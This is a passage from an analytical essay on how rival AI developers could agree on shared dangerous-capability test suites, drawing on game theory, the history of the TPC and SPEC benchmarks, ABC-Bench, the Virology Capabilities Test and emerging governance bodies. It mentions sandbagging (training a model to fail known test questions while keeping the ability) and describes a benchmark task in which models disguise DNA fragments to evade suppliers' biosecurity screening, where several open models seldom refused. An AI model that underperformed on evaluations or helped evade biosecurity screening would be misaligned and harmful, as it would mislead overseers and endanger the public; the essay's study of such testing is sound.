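Now suppose A and B have agreed on a suite and must decide how strictly to test. Strict testing means thorough elicitation and a threshold that a dangerous model would probably exceed. Lenient testing costs less and is more likely to clear the model for release.

| | B tests strictly | B tests leniently |
|---|---|---|
| A tests strictly | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A tests leniently | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

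Whatever B does, A does better by testing leniently. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B is strict, and 1 instead of 0 if B is lenient. The same is true for B, so both test leniently and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both tested strictly. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Moving first no longer helps, because if A publicly commits to testing strictly, B's best reply is still to test leniently.

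Neither outcome is a convention in Lewis's sense. If both developers test strictly, each would prefer to test leniently while the other stays strict, so the arrangement is unstable. Lenient testing by both is stable, but it fails condition 4 because each developer would still prefer its rival to be strict.

Strict testing can last if developers face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each developer tests strictly until it catches the other being lenient, and from then on tests leniently itself. A developer that cheats gains one point in the current round and loses two in every later round. If it gives each round a fraction *d* of the weight of the one before, cheating brings no net gain as long as *d* is at least one third. Slower detection raises this minimum. If a rival needs *k* rounds to notice, *d* to the power of *k* must be at least one third, so with a delay of four rounds *d* must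 be at least about 0.76. A developer would always gain from leniency that nobody could detect. This is a practical problem for AI testing, since Reed and colleagues found that none of the three 2025 reports they examined described its elicitation in full.

The economist Robert Sugden also counts reciprocal arrangements of this kind as conventions. His example is two academics who swap houses every summer, each looking after the other's house as long as the other does the same. Including such cases means dropping Lewis's condition 4.

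Enforcement can also make strict testing the better choice whatever the rival does. If an outside body catches every lenient tester, a fine of more than one point is enough. If it catches only one in four, the fine has to be more than four points.

Social norms can have some of the same effect. In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguished norms that solve coordination problems from norms that keep people cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), explains that people prefer to follow a social norm if they expect most others to follow it and believe that others think they should. Suppose a developer that tests leniently while its rival is strict loses two points' worth of reputation and self-respect. Its payoff falls from 4 to 2, below the 3 it would get by testing strictly, so strict testing by both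 becomes stable. Lenient testing by both is also stable, because the norm doesn't influence developers who expect everyone to ignore it.

Agreement on format, such as a common reporting checklist, is mostly like agreement on which suite to use, because a developer that departs from it gains little and makes its own results harder to compare. Agreement on strictness needs repeated interaction, reputation or enforcement to last. Many choices involve both format and strictness. For example, counting ten attempts instead of one changes the reporting format, but it can also change a score greatly, and the ten-attempt score is the more cautious one in a test for danger.

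The first game also assumes that both developers want comparable results. A developer whose model would look bad beside a rival's may prefer a suite that nobody else runs.

### How rival computer makers agreed

Computer makers faced both problems in the 1980s. Buyers had long used benchmarks to choose computers, and by 1976 the US government was using standard test programs in its purchasing. But sellers chose how to present their machines' performance. In 1988, rival vendors set up two consortia to agree on tests: the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), for database systems, and the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), at first for processors.

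*Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998), the Transaction Processing Performance Council's own account of its history, reports that vendors in the mid-1980s advertised their scores on TP1, a test of cash-machine transactions that originated at IBM. TP1 left out the network and the pauses that real users make, which inflated the results, and nobody supervised the testing. In 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 others anonymously published a more demanding test called DebitCredit. It included the network and the users, and it required the system to complete 95 per cent of transactions in under a second and vendors to publish the system's full cost. Vendors began to advertise DebitCredit scores too, but they often dropped the requirements that hurt their results.

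The vendors had common tests but still had a reason to run them leniently. They also had a reason to want the practice to end, because their competitors' misleading claims were damaging everyone's credibility. In August 1988 the industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the TPC. The TPC released its first test, TPC-A, in November 1989. It kept most of DebitCredit but relaxed the time limit, requiring 90 per cent of transactions to finish in under two seconds.

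SPEC began with four workstation makers, Apollo, Hewlett-Packard, MIPS and Sun, and the trade paper *E. E. Times*. Dixit writes in *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks* that vendors had until then been "unable or unwilling to agree" on standard tests. SPEC chose programs that people actually used, such as a compiler and a circuit simulator, and measured how long each took to run. Engineers from rival companies met for intense five-day workshops, called bench-a-thons, to get the same source code working on all their machines.

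Members' commercial interests affected which tests they wanted. The TPC's second test, TPC-B, left out the network and the users' terminals. Companies that sold only servers or database software argued that this was closer to what their customers bought. Opponents replied that it would make systems look artificially fast and cheap. The council published TPC-B in August 1990 and kept TPC-A, so the members in effect avoided choosing between the two. TPC-A became more popular, with about 300 published results to TPC-B's 130.

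SPEC's 1989 suite produced a single overall score, the SPECmark, which became popular. For the 1992 suite, SPEC's members voted against an overall score because they considered integer and floating-point calculations fundamentally different.

### Gaming and enforcement

As soon as vendors published TPC results, their rivals began to complain. The council already required a full report on every test, but it had no procedure for handling challenges. During 1990 and 1991 it assigned them to a Technical Advisory Board, which investigates each complaint and makes a recommendation. The full council then debates and votes, and if it finds a serious breach, it removes the result from the official list. In June 1991 the council adopted rules on advertising, which it has sometimes enforced with fines. In 2009 it reprimanded the database company Oracle for breaking them.

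The best-known dispute began in April 1993, when a consulting firm, the Standish Group, accused Oracle of adding an option to its database software only to raise its TPC-A scores. Oracle denied this and pointed out that the rules did not forbid such a feature, a defense Shanley concedes was partly justified. The council never ruled on the case. That September it banned "benchmark specials", meaning features designed mainly to improve test results, with no corresponding real-world use. It also required certified auditors to approve every result before a vendor published it. Oracle chose not to test its option against the new rule and had withdrawn all its results by October 1994.

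Vendors also found ways around the cost rules. In the early TPC tests, they could simulate users with software but had to include the price of the terminals that real users would have needed. They soon came up with special low-cost equipment to keep the total down (IT Jungle, 2004).

Partly because of such tactics, TPC scores rose faster than real performance. The best TPC-A result rose from 33 transactions per second to 3,692, about 111 times as many. Shanley accepts that this exaggerates the real gain, because the first results came from badly tuned systems and vendors learned from one another how to run the test well. But he credits the test with exposing real faults, which vendors then fixed.

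SPEC had similar trouble with matrix300, one of the ten programs in its 1989 suite. The program only multiplied matrices, and *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, notes that it spent 99 per cent of its running time on a single line of code. Companies bought or built software to speed up that line. *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released* (Case, 1992) reports that one such tool could improve a machine's matrix300 result by a factor of five or more. The SPECmark was the geometric mean of ten results, so a fivefold gain on one program raised the overall score by about 17 per cent. Case considers the technique legitimate and often useful, but the benchmark overstated how much it would help with ordinary programs.

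The problem persists. In a note added to a 2023 result, SPEC ruled that the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, had used advance knowledge of one test program's code and data, and said it would no longer publish results obtained this way. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that the compiler was Intel's and that the ruling affected more than 2,600 results.

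### New versions

SPEC's main remedy was to replace its tests. The 1992 suite dropped matrix300 and had 20 programs instead of ten. IBM's POWERstation 560 scored 40 per cent lower on the new floating-point tests than on the old ones, while Sun's SPARCstation 2 scored only 17 per cent lower. Eight months later, Case found that vendors still liked to quote their 1989 scores because these were usually higher. The new suite thus reopened the question of which tests to use, and this time vendors had an obvious reason to prefer the old ones.

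Three years later SPEC replaced the suite again. Reilly (1995), in *SPEC Discusses the History & Reasoning Behind SPEC95*, explains that the fastest machines were finishing some programs in under a minute, so small timing errors distorted the results. The programs had also become less like the ones people were running. SPEC hoped frequent updates would encourage vendors to make general improvements instead of tuning their machines to the test. But later suites lasted longer. SPEC's timeline lists new processor suites at the end of 1999, in 2006 and in 2017.

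The TPC replaced its early tests with more realistic ones. For a long time, it left vendors to write their own software to meet its specifications. Morgan (2007), in *Transaction Processing Council Launches TPC-E Benchmark*, reports that TPC-E was the TPC's first test with standardized, freely available code.

The two histories fit the model fairly well. Vendors that could not agree in the mid-1980s have since shared test suites for decades, and whatever honesty they achieved in reporting results came from disclosure, audits, bans and fines. But both consortia survived, so their histories provide little evidence about how often such attempts fail.

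### When a high score brings costs

A high score on a computer-industry benchmark helps sell the product, but a high score on a dangerous-capability test can bring burdens such as extra safeguards or a delayed release. A developer that wants to avoid them has a reason to understate what its model can do.

SPEC and the TPC try to stop vendors from using tricks to raise their scores. In a test for dangerous capabilities, however, testers should use every trick they can find, because an attacker might find it too. Rules against gaming these tests would therefore have to set a minimum level of effort. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a vendor used a forbidden feature, but it is harder to judge whether a developer tried hard enough to get the most out of its model. The closest equivalent to a benchmark special would be training a model to fail the questions in a known test while leaving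 the underlying ability intact.

Competing AI developers would also be less effective at policing one another than TPC members were. TPC members had strong reasons to read one another's reports closely, since a rival's inflated score could cost them sales. An AI developer, too, loses if a competitor tests leniently and gets to market sooner. But to prove that the tests were lenient, it would have to get the competitor's model to perform better than the competitor reported, and it usually has access only to the public version, with its refusals in place. Buyers apply less pressure as well. A customer choosing a database has a direct interest in an honest speed test, but most of the people a bioweapon might harm are not the AI developer's customers.

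The contrast is less sharp for cyber attack, because the skills are also useful for defence and ordinary programming. Z.ai published its CyberGym score as a selling point. A developer in this position may want a high score that is still below the pass mark.

Developers also do not always act as the second game predicts. OpenAI built harder cyber tests for GPT-6 Astra and then declared its Critical threshold met, which put the company at some disadvantage. OpenAI may have found lenient testing less attractive than the payoffs in the table imply, because it was concerned about the danger or about its reputation if others discovered the capability first.

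## How tests are picked and how competitors come to accept them

Rival computer makers could build their shared tests from the many programs people already ran. Developers testing for dangerous capabilities have far fewer options because nobody can safely use the real task. They have to write a substitute or adopt someone else's, and practical concerns strongly influence that choice. A test is easier to adopt if software can mark it cheaply, human scores are available for comparison, and current models still have room to improve on it. It also helps if the questions have not leaked into training data and publishing the test would not help an attacker.

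### Choosing the tasks

These demands can conflict, as they do in SecureBio's ABC-Bench. It tests AI agents, meaning models that use software tools to work through a task, on biology that could serve either research or misuse. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, recommend that tests of this kind should:

1. measure skills that could help someone cause serious biological harm, while revealing as little hazardous information as possible;
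2. give the model the tools it would have in practice;
3. together cover a wide range of skills;
4. together match the steps on a path to harm;
5. use objective scoring that other people can reproduce;
6. run quickly and in large numbers;
7. include a human baseline from a precisely described group.

The requirements about skills, tools, range and steps keep a test close to what it is meant to measure. Speed is mostly a convenience, although a test that takes months is of little use to a developer about to release a model. Objective scoring makes results more trustworthy, but it restricts testers to tasks with answers that software can check.

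ABC-Bench has three tasks. In Fragment Design, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order from a supplier and join into a longer sequence. In Screening Evasion, it must disguise the pieces so that suppliers' checks for dangerous sequences miss them. In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes code that makes a laboratory robot join the pieces. Liu and colleagues compared eight models with biologists who had a doctorate or similar industry experience and at least two years of Python programming. The biologists had up to five hours for each task and earned $200 for each one they finished.

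| Task | Human experts' average | Lowest and highest model averages |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 0.33 | 0.70 and 1.00 |
| Screening Evasion (four models only) | 0.22 | 0.39 and 0.78 |
| Liquid Handling Robot | 0.20 | 0.51 and 1.00 |

The models did much better than the people, but the format favoured the models because every task was a coding problem. A biologist would normally design DNA fragments by hand or with a dedicated tool, and several of the experts lost marks through programming errors. Liu and colleagues name reliance on code as the most important limit on what ABC-Bench covers. The preference for automatic marking thus affected both the choice of tasks and the human scores used to judge the models' results.

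ABC-Bench has already lost much of its ability to measure improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got full marks in every run of the robot task, so the task can't show whether a later model is better. It can still help rule out danger in weaker models.

Matching tasks to steps on a path to harm should let testers estimate whether a model could complete the whole path. If a model succeeded at each of three steps in 80 per cent of attempts, and the steps were independent, it would complete all three about 51 per cent of the time. ABC-Bench's scores don't allow this calculation because they include partial credit. For example, a model would earn points for fragments that got past the screening and were the right size to order, even if they failed to join into the intended sequence and were therefore useless to an attacker. Gemini's 0.78 on Screening Evasion therefore doesn't mean it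 succeeded 78 per cent of the time. The three tasks also leave out other steps on the path, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

In a check of one task in a real laboratory, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote scripts for a laboratory robot while a person sent it photographs of the equipment and passed on any error messages. It succeeded in all three experiments, and sequencing confirmed that the DNA had joined correctly. The model had done worse in the simulated version, probably because it did not always check its own work. With a person reporting each error, it kept correcting the script until the script ran. Three runs with a standard commercial kit are a small sample, but they suggest that the simulation understated what the model could do with a helper.

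The Screening Evasion task was the closest to misuse and the hardest to score. Liu and colleagues worded the prompt to conceal its purpose, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt, and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent. The averages exclude refusals, so these four models have no usable score. A developer can get around this by testing a version of its own model that seldom refuses. Outside test makers usually can't do this themselves, so they depend on the developer's cooperation for the most important results.

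### The Virology Capabilities Test

Five of the six developers compared earlier run SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and the European Commission plans to use it too. SecureBio and its collaborators introduced the test in April 2025 with 322 questions contributed by dozens of expert virologists. The troubleshooting questions often include an image, and many require knowledge that people gain more from experience than from textbooks. Troubleshooting is a plausible obstacle for a novice, so these questions suit what the test is meant to measure.

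To get a human baseline, the test makers gave virologists questions from their own specialities and let them use the internet. The virologists averaged 22.1 per cent, and OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, did better than 94 per cent of them.

The expert average of 22 per cent is low partly because an answer must pick out every correct statement and no wrong ones. If a question has five statements and a person judges each one independently, someone who judges 73 per cent of statements correctly will get about 21 per cent of questions right. To score 52 per cent, as Reflection AI's Beam did, a model would have to judge about 88 per cent of statements correctly. Under these assumptions, a score two and a half times as high reflects a much smaller difference in knowledge. The advantage of the strict rule is that it makes lucky guesses rare and leaves more room for scores to rise.

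The list of statements is mainly there for convenience, since it lets software mark the answers and any developer run the test without hiring virologists. But a beginner with a failed experiment has no list of possible causes to show the model. They start with an incomplete description of what went wrong, and the model has to ask the right questions or suggest the causes itself. The VCT measures whether a model can recognise good advice, which is related to giving it but easier to score.

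SecureBio keeps most of the questions private. This makes it less likely that a model has seen the answers in training, and it avoids giving attackers useful troubleshooting advice. But most outside scientists can't check the questions for errors, so a developer that adopts the test has to rely on SecureBio's reviewers more than it would with a public benchmark.

### A benchmark made with the government

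The US government has helped make its own test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, which the data company Scale AI released in October 2026 with CAISSI, the government's testing centre. The two organisations had agreed to work together in February 2025. Scale asked which areas of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

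DualChem has 600 questions on subjects including how to design and make molecules. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests, but DualChem asks realistic questions that could have a legitimate or a harmful use. Scale tested about 30 leading models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent, so later models have room to improve.

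Scale also found that the models' ratings of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts', and that the models usually answered even when they recognised a possible harmful use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected the models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

These findings concern the models' knowledge and caution. Sehwag said the team also wanted to study uplift, but neither accuracy nor refusals measure it directly. A model could answer most of the questions correctly and still leave a novice unable to do the chemistry.

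Scale has kept DualChem's data private. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, argues that governments need tests of their own because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, meaning they do better on familiar questions without getting better at the skill. That is a good reason for secrecy, but secrecy also limits DualChem's value as a shared suite. If only the government can run it, developers can't use it during training to see whether a model is becoming more dangerous. Scale, which has a testing business, told FedScoop that it could build similar benchmarks in any area the government wanted.

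### From one developer to the next

Most shared tests spread without anyone agreeing to share them. Liu and colleagues note that Anthropic used tasks from ABC-Bench in its May 2025 report on Claude 4, and OpenAI used some in three reports that July and August. The paper with the full benchmark and its human scores came out in 2026, so both companies adopted the tasks before outside researchers could examine the complete design. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or SecureBio may have offered the same tasks to both.

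Under this arrangement, each developer decides for itself which tests to run. Outsiders can criticise a choice after the system card appears, but they can't block it. A developer can drop a test at the next release and lose only the comparison with rivals and with its own earlier models.

Shared software makes it easier for developers to copy each other's tests. Liu and colleagues ran their models in Inspect, a testing program from UK AISI. A developer that already uses Inspect can add another test written for it with little extra work, so UK AISI can make developers' methods more alike without telling anyone which tests to run.

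The Frontier Model Forum gives companies a place to discuss their choices directly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The member companies fund it and provide much of its expertise. Outsiders can comment on its publications but can't vote on them, and a member that ignores the publications faces no penalty. The Forum's own comparison showed that members' biology thresholds still differed.

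### Agreements with governments

Government testers can see models that the public can't. In August 2024 the US centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Under agreements like these, the government's scientists choose what to test and the developer decides what to do about the results. Outside researchers have little chance to object, because much of the testing is confidential.

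The agreements are voluntary, but a US developer has other reasons to cooperate. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* says the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in mid-2026 showed that Washington could switch off a leading model overnight. A company that fears a sudden shutdown order may prefer regular testing.

Britain's AI Security Institute is trying to influence developers' methods more widely. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) offers to help developers establish practices that could later inform formal standards. The institute says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements", so developers can decline its advice.

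The White House has left most of the work to the companies. In September 2026 it persuaded several of them to sign an accord on internal controls. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical threats and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then examines the monitoring and the internal checks, and an independent committee of the board reviews the audits. The accord has no formal means of enforcement.

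CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set deadlines. The companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The accord could make companies' procedures more alike without giving them any shared tests. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own rules, but those rules may differ greatly between companies.

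### The European route

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice published in July 2025, which independent experts drafted after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups. The code covers chemical and biological weapons, cyber attack, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but it doesn't prescribe a fixed list of benchmarks.

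Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act still applies to Meta, which has to satisfy the Commission in some other way. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission also needs tests that it can run itself or hire others to run. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help, with separate contracts for areas such as weapons and cyber attack. The organisations that win such contracts can have more practical influence than the Act's general wording. If the Commission's contractors use the VCT, a developer has a strong reason to run it first, even if no rule names it, because a surprise in the Commission's results could harm the developer.

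### Formal standards

Traditional standards bodies give outsiders more of a say, but they are slower. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, usually publishes a draft, invites comments from anyone and then revises it. Its guidelines on managing the misuse of powerful models, for example, went through two public drafts in 2024 and 2025. Developers don't have to follow NIST's guidance unless a law or contract requires it.

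National standards bodies vote on drafts at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A draft normally passes if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A company that dislikes a draft has to persuade its national delegation, and a single objector can't block a draft. This process works well for terms, reporting rules and management procedures, which can stay the same for years, but poorly for individual test questions, because models may be getting full marks on them before the vote.

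Independent testers have also begun to set terms for their own work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including access to the model, independence from the developer and openness about the results. The standard covers the relationship between tester and developer, who still choose the tests themselves. A testing organisation can refuse work that falls short of the standard, but the developer can then look for a less demanding tester.

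### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would test all the most capable models itself. His example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded private body that polices American brokers under government oversight. TechCentral reports that the new body would test for cyber risks, biological risks, and deception or agentic risks. Independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

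At first, companies would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the US market. Start-ups and academic projects would be exempt. Hassabis expected companies to want to take part early because being tested would mark them as leaders. He told Axios this would be a "prestige kind of asset".

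The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he argued for industry funding because the body would need a large budget to attract top technical staff and pay for the computing power that large-scale tests require. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the proposal. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had argued in June for a federal agency modeled on the US aviation regulator, with legal power to block unsafe models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that the success of a regulator like FINRA would depend on the details of its design.

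OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. According to Stan's (2026) account of that report, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the group's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had wanted federal oversight, Stan adds, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

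Stan adds that, according to later reports, the authority's standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and certification of outside auditors. Nobody had yet set out its enforcement powers. These matter because, without them, rivals that share a suite still have a reason to test leniently. FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the business, and the government supervises how it uses that power. Hassabis's original plan would eventually have had similar force, since it would have kept models that failed out of the US market. Without government backing, a developer could leave the authority and release its model anyway.

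The July plan called for government oversight, which gave its supporters their main reply to critics of self-regulation. The companies no longer had that reply in September, and Bill Gates was among those who said that self-regulation was not enough. An independent board could still help, but only if the companies that pay for the authority can't remove board members over verdicts they dislike.

### Whether competitors may agree

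US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit competition. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development and said the government would need to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, saw no need for one. OpenAI had already been discussing safety with Google and Anthropic for several weeks.

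Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law along with the Justice Department, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an antitrust exemption and new regulation at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson, who said he was giving a personal opinion, feared that the two together would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, went further and called the request for an exemption a ruse.

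Other officials thought companies could cooperate on safety under existing law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said legitimate work on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, invited AI companies to bring him their concerns. He also alluded to a 2014 statement in which the two agencies said properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law.

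That statement covers technical information such as the signs of a particular attack. Mondaq's commentary suggests that joint testing can also be lawful, but that discussions of technical standards, model capabilities and release dates are closer to breaking the law. For shared suites, the legal risk therefore depends on what the companies do with the scores, and is greatest for the agreements that would most restrict developers. Companies that agree to run the VCT in the same format can still release whatever they like, but an agreement not to release any model above a certain score restricts what they can sell. A court might treat that as a limit on competition even if the motive was safety.

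Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One thought a standards body could work within existing law. Another warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. A third cited the National Society of Professional Engineers case (1978), in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding as protecting the public and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. The Chamber is a business lobby, and it neither names the experts nor says how many there were, so its survey is more useful for the arguments than for the balance of opinion.

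Guidance would reassure companies by telling them what the agencies intend to do, and courts may find it persuasive. It would not fully protect companies, because private parties can still sue. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit that accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow the technology down.

### Who writes the standard

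Smaller developers worry more about who controls the standards than about whether standards exist. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but objected to a small group with shared commercial interests writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

Developers of open-weight models have a particular reason for concern, because they can't monitor or recall a model once people have downloaded it. A company that sells access through its own servers can respond to a bad result on a capability test by adding filters and watching for misuse, but an open-weight developer may have to remove the capability or withhold the model. If companies that keep their weights private set the pass marks, they could burden their open competitors far more than themselves, whether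 or not they meant to.

Hassabis's proposal answers part of this objection. It would apply the same standards to open and closed models, give open-source developers a place on the board and exempt start-ups. But the board seat would not let open-source developers block decisions, and a start-up would lose its exemption once its model became good enough to compete. TechCentral points out that Hassabis did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models, and several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

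Safety is also a reason to treat open models strictly. In ABC-Bench, the open-weight models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.57 and 0.44 on Screening Evasion, compared with 0.22 for the human experts, and the models seldom refused. Liu and colleagues argue that open models need especially careful safeguards because nobody can take them back or control who uses them. A standard that burdens open models more may respond to a real difference in risk, give the companies that wrote it a commercial advantage, or do both. Outsiders can't easily tell which unless the body publishes its reasons for each pass mark.

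Companies have also taken different sides in different agreements. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six countries and ten companies backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" in November 2026. They promised to develop and follow common technical standards and to allow some independent testing. Cohere signed alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that Gomez had criticised two months earlier. Google, which is helping to set up the Standards Authority, had not signed, and neither had Meta, the United States or China. The signatories have not yet made clear how they will enforce the promises.

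## Whether an agreed suite can avoid being arbitrary

The countries and companies that signed the Paris call promised to develop common technical standards, and any such standard will have to favour some tests over others. People who dislike the selection may call it arbitrary. The word has at least three meanings, and a suite can be arbitrary in one sense but not the others.

A choice may be arbitrary because another would have served just as well, as with driving on the right, though "optional" is a clearer word for this. It may also be unreasoned, as when a developer copies a rival's list of tests without asking what they are for. Or it may be made without regard to the capability being tested. A developer that picked its biology tests only because they were inexpensive would have a reason, but one unrelated to biological weapons.

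An unreasoned choice of test can still be constrained by the capability the test is meant to measure. If a committee found ten good virology tests and drew one from a hat, it would have no reason to prefer that test to the other nine, but any test it drew would be a good one.

Under Lewis's definition, a convention must have an alternative that people would have been content to share, but they can still have good reasons for the one they follow. Once a convention exists, one reason is always that everyone else follows it. A developer can sensibly run the Virology Capabilities Test because its rivals report their scores on it, but that reason would apply equally to a useless test. For safety, it matters whether the choice was also constrained by what the test is meant to measure.

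### Conventions guided by experiment

Physicists have faced a similar question about their laws. In *Science and Hypothesis*, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré asked how anyone could test the law that a body's acceleration equals the force on it divided by its mass. The test needs a way to measure force without relying on the law. A physicist could hang the same weight from two bodies in turn, and call the forces holding them up equal if both balance. But an object's weight changes slightly from place to place, and the method assumes that action and reaction are equal. Measuring mass raises similar difficulties. Poincaré concluded that physicists use the law to define force. No experiment can refute a definition, so he counted the law as a convention.

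Poincaré's verdict on such laws was "Conventions, yes; arbitrary, no". He added that they would become arbitrary if people lost sight of the experiments that led the founders of the science to adopt them, which were imperfect but good enough to justify the choice. In his preface, he explains that scientists are free to choose, but experience helps them find the most convenient path. He compares their laws to those of a wise absolute monarch who consults his council of state.

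Developers can lose sight of why a suite includes certain tests, in the way Poincaré describes. Troubleshooting questions make sense in a virology test because beginners plausibly get stuck when an experiment fails. If trials show that beginners get stuck somewhere else, a developer that keeps this reason in mind will replace the questions or add others, while one that runs them only because they have always been in the suite may not notice the problem. AI testers also have far less evidence about what holds beginners back than Poincaré's physicists had for Newton's laws.

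### Degrees of convention

Some conventions are more arbitrary than others. Drivers have only two sides of the road to choose from, but a huge number of words could have come to mean "fork". In *Measuring Conventionality*, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor (2020) proposes measuring how easily a practice could have turned out differently by the entropy of its possible outcomes. This is the sum, over all outcomes, of *p* × log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the outcome's probability. A practice that was certain to emerge has an entropy of zero, and one with two equally likely outcomes has an entropy of one bit. Entropy rises with more outcomes or more even odds.

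O'Connor applies the measure to word order. A subject, verb and object can come in six orders, so the entropy would be 2.59 bits if all six were equally common. In a sample of 402 languages, two orders account for 87 per cent, and the entropy is 1.57 bits. Some orders may work better because they spread information more evenly through a sentence, although related languages may also have inherited the same order. O'Connor concludes that most practices are partly useful and partly conventional. *Inherent and probabilistic naturalness* (Gasparri, 2024) describes a growing consensus that conventions come in degrees.

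Suppose any of four virology tests could have become the shared one. If all four were equally likely, the entropy of the choice would be 2 bits. If one had an 85 per cent chance and the others 5 per cent each, it would be about 0.85 bits. The favourite may have been likely to win because it was cheap or because the largest developer already used it, so the lower figure doesn't show that it was the best test. Entropy measures how open the choice was, but not whether it was constrained by what the test was meant to measure.

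### Two panels from one specification

Suppose experts write a specification for a virology test, stating which skills it should cover, how hard the questions should be and how to mark them. They then write 1,000 questions that meet the specification. A computer draws 100 at random for panel A and another 100 for panel B, and the developers have to agree on one panel.

Nobody could give a reason from virology for preferring panel A to panel B. Either could reasonably be chosen, but the choice can still affect a verdict. A model that would answer 60 per cent of the whole bank correctly would typically score about 5 points above or below 60 on a random panel, and its scores on A and B would differ by more than about 14 points one time in twenty. If the pass mark were 65, the model would reach it on roughly one panel in six. Developers that share a panel can compare their models fairly, but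 they can't assume that the models that passed would also have passed on the other panel.

The experts can remove this error by running all 1,000 questions, but that won't fix a fault in the specification. If the specification leaves out the production of large quantities of virus, every panel and the whole bank will leave it out too. Unlike the choice of panel, the choice of specification is open to argument and evidence. For example, someone could claim that most novices fail at large-scale production, and a trial could show that this is wrong.

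O'Connor's measure gives very different answers depending on what counts as an outcome. If each possible panel is a separate outcome, a random draw of 100 questions from 1,000 has an entropy of about 464 bits. If all panels from one specification are the same outcome, the entropy is zero. O'Connor accepts this dependence and recommends choosing the description to suit the question. Comparing specifications suits the question of what a suite leaves out.

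### How people chose a scale of temperature

Testers choose a specification before they can check it against the target. Scientists were once in the same position with temperature. *Inventing Temperature* (Chang, 2004) describes how they came to trust thermometers when they had only other thermometers to check them against. In 1693, the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman kept his own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another" (quoted in NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*).

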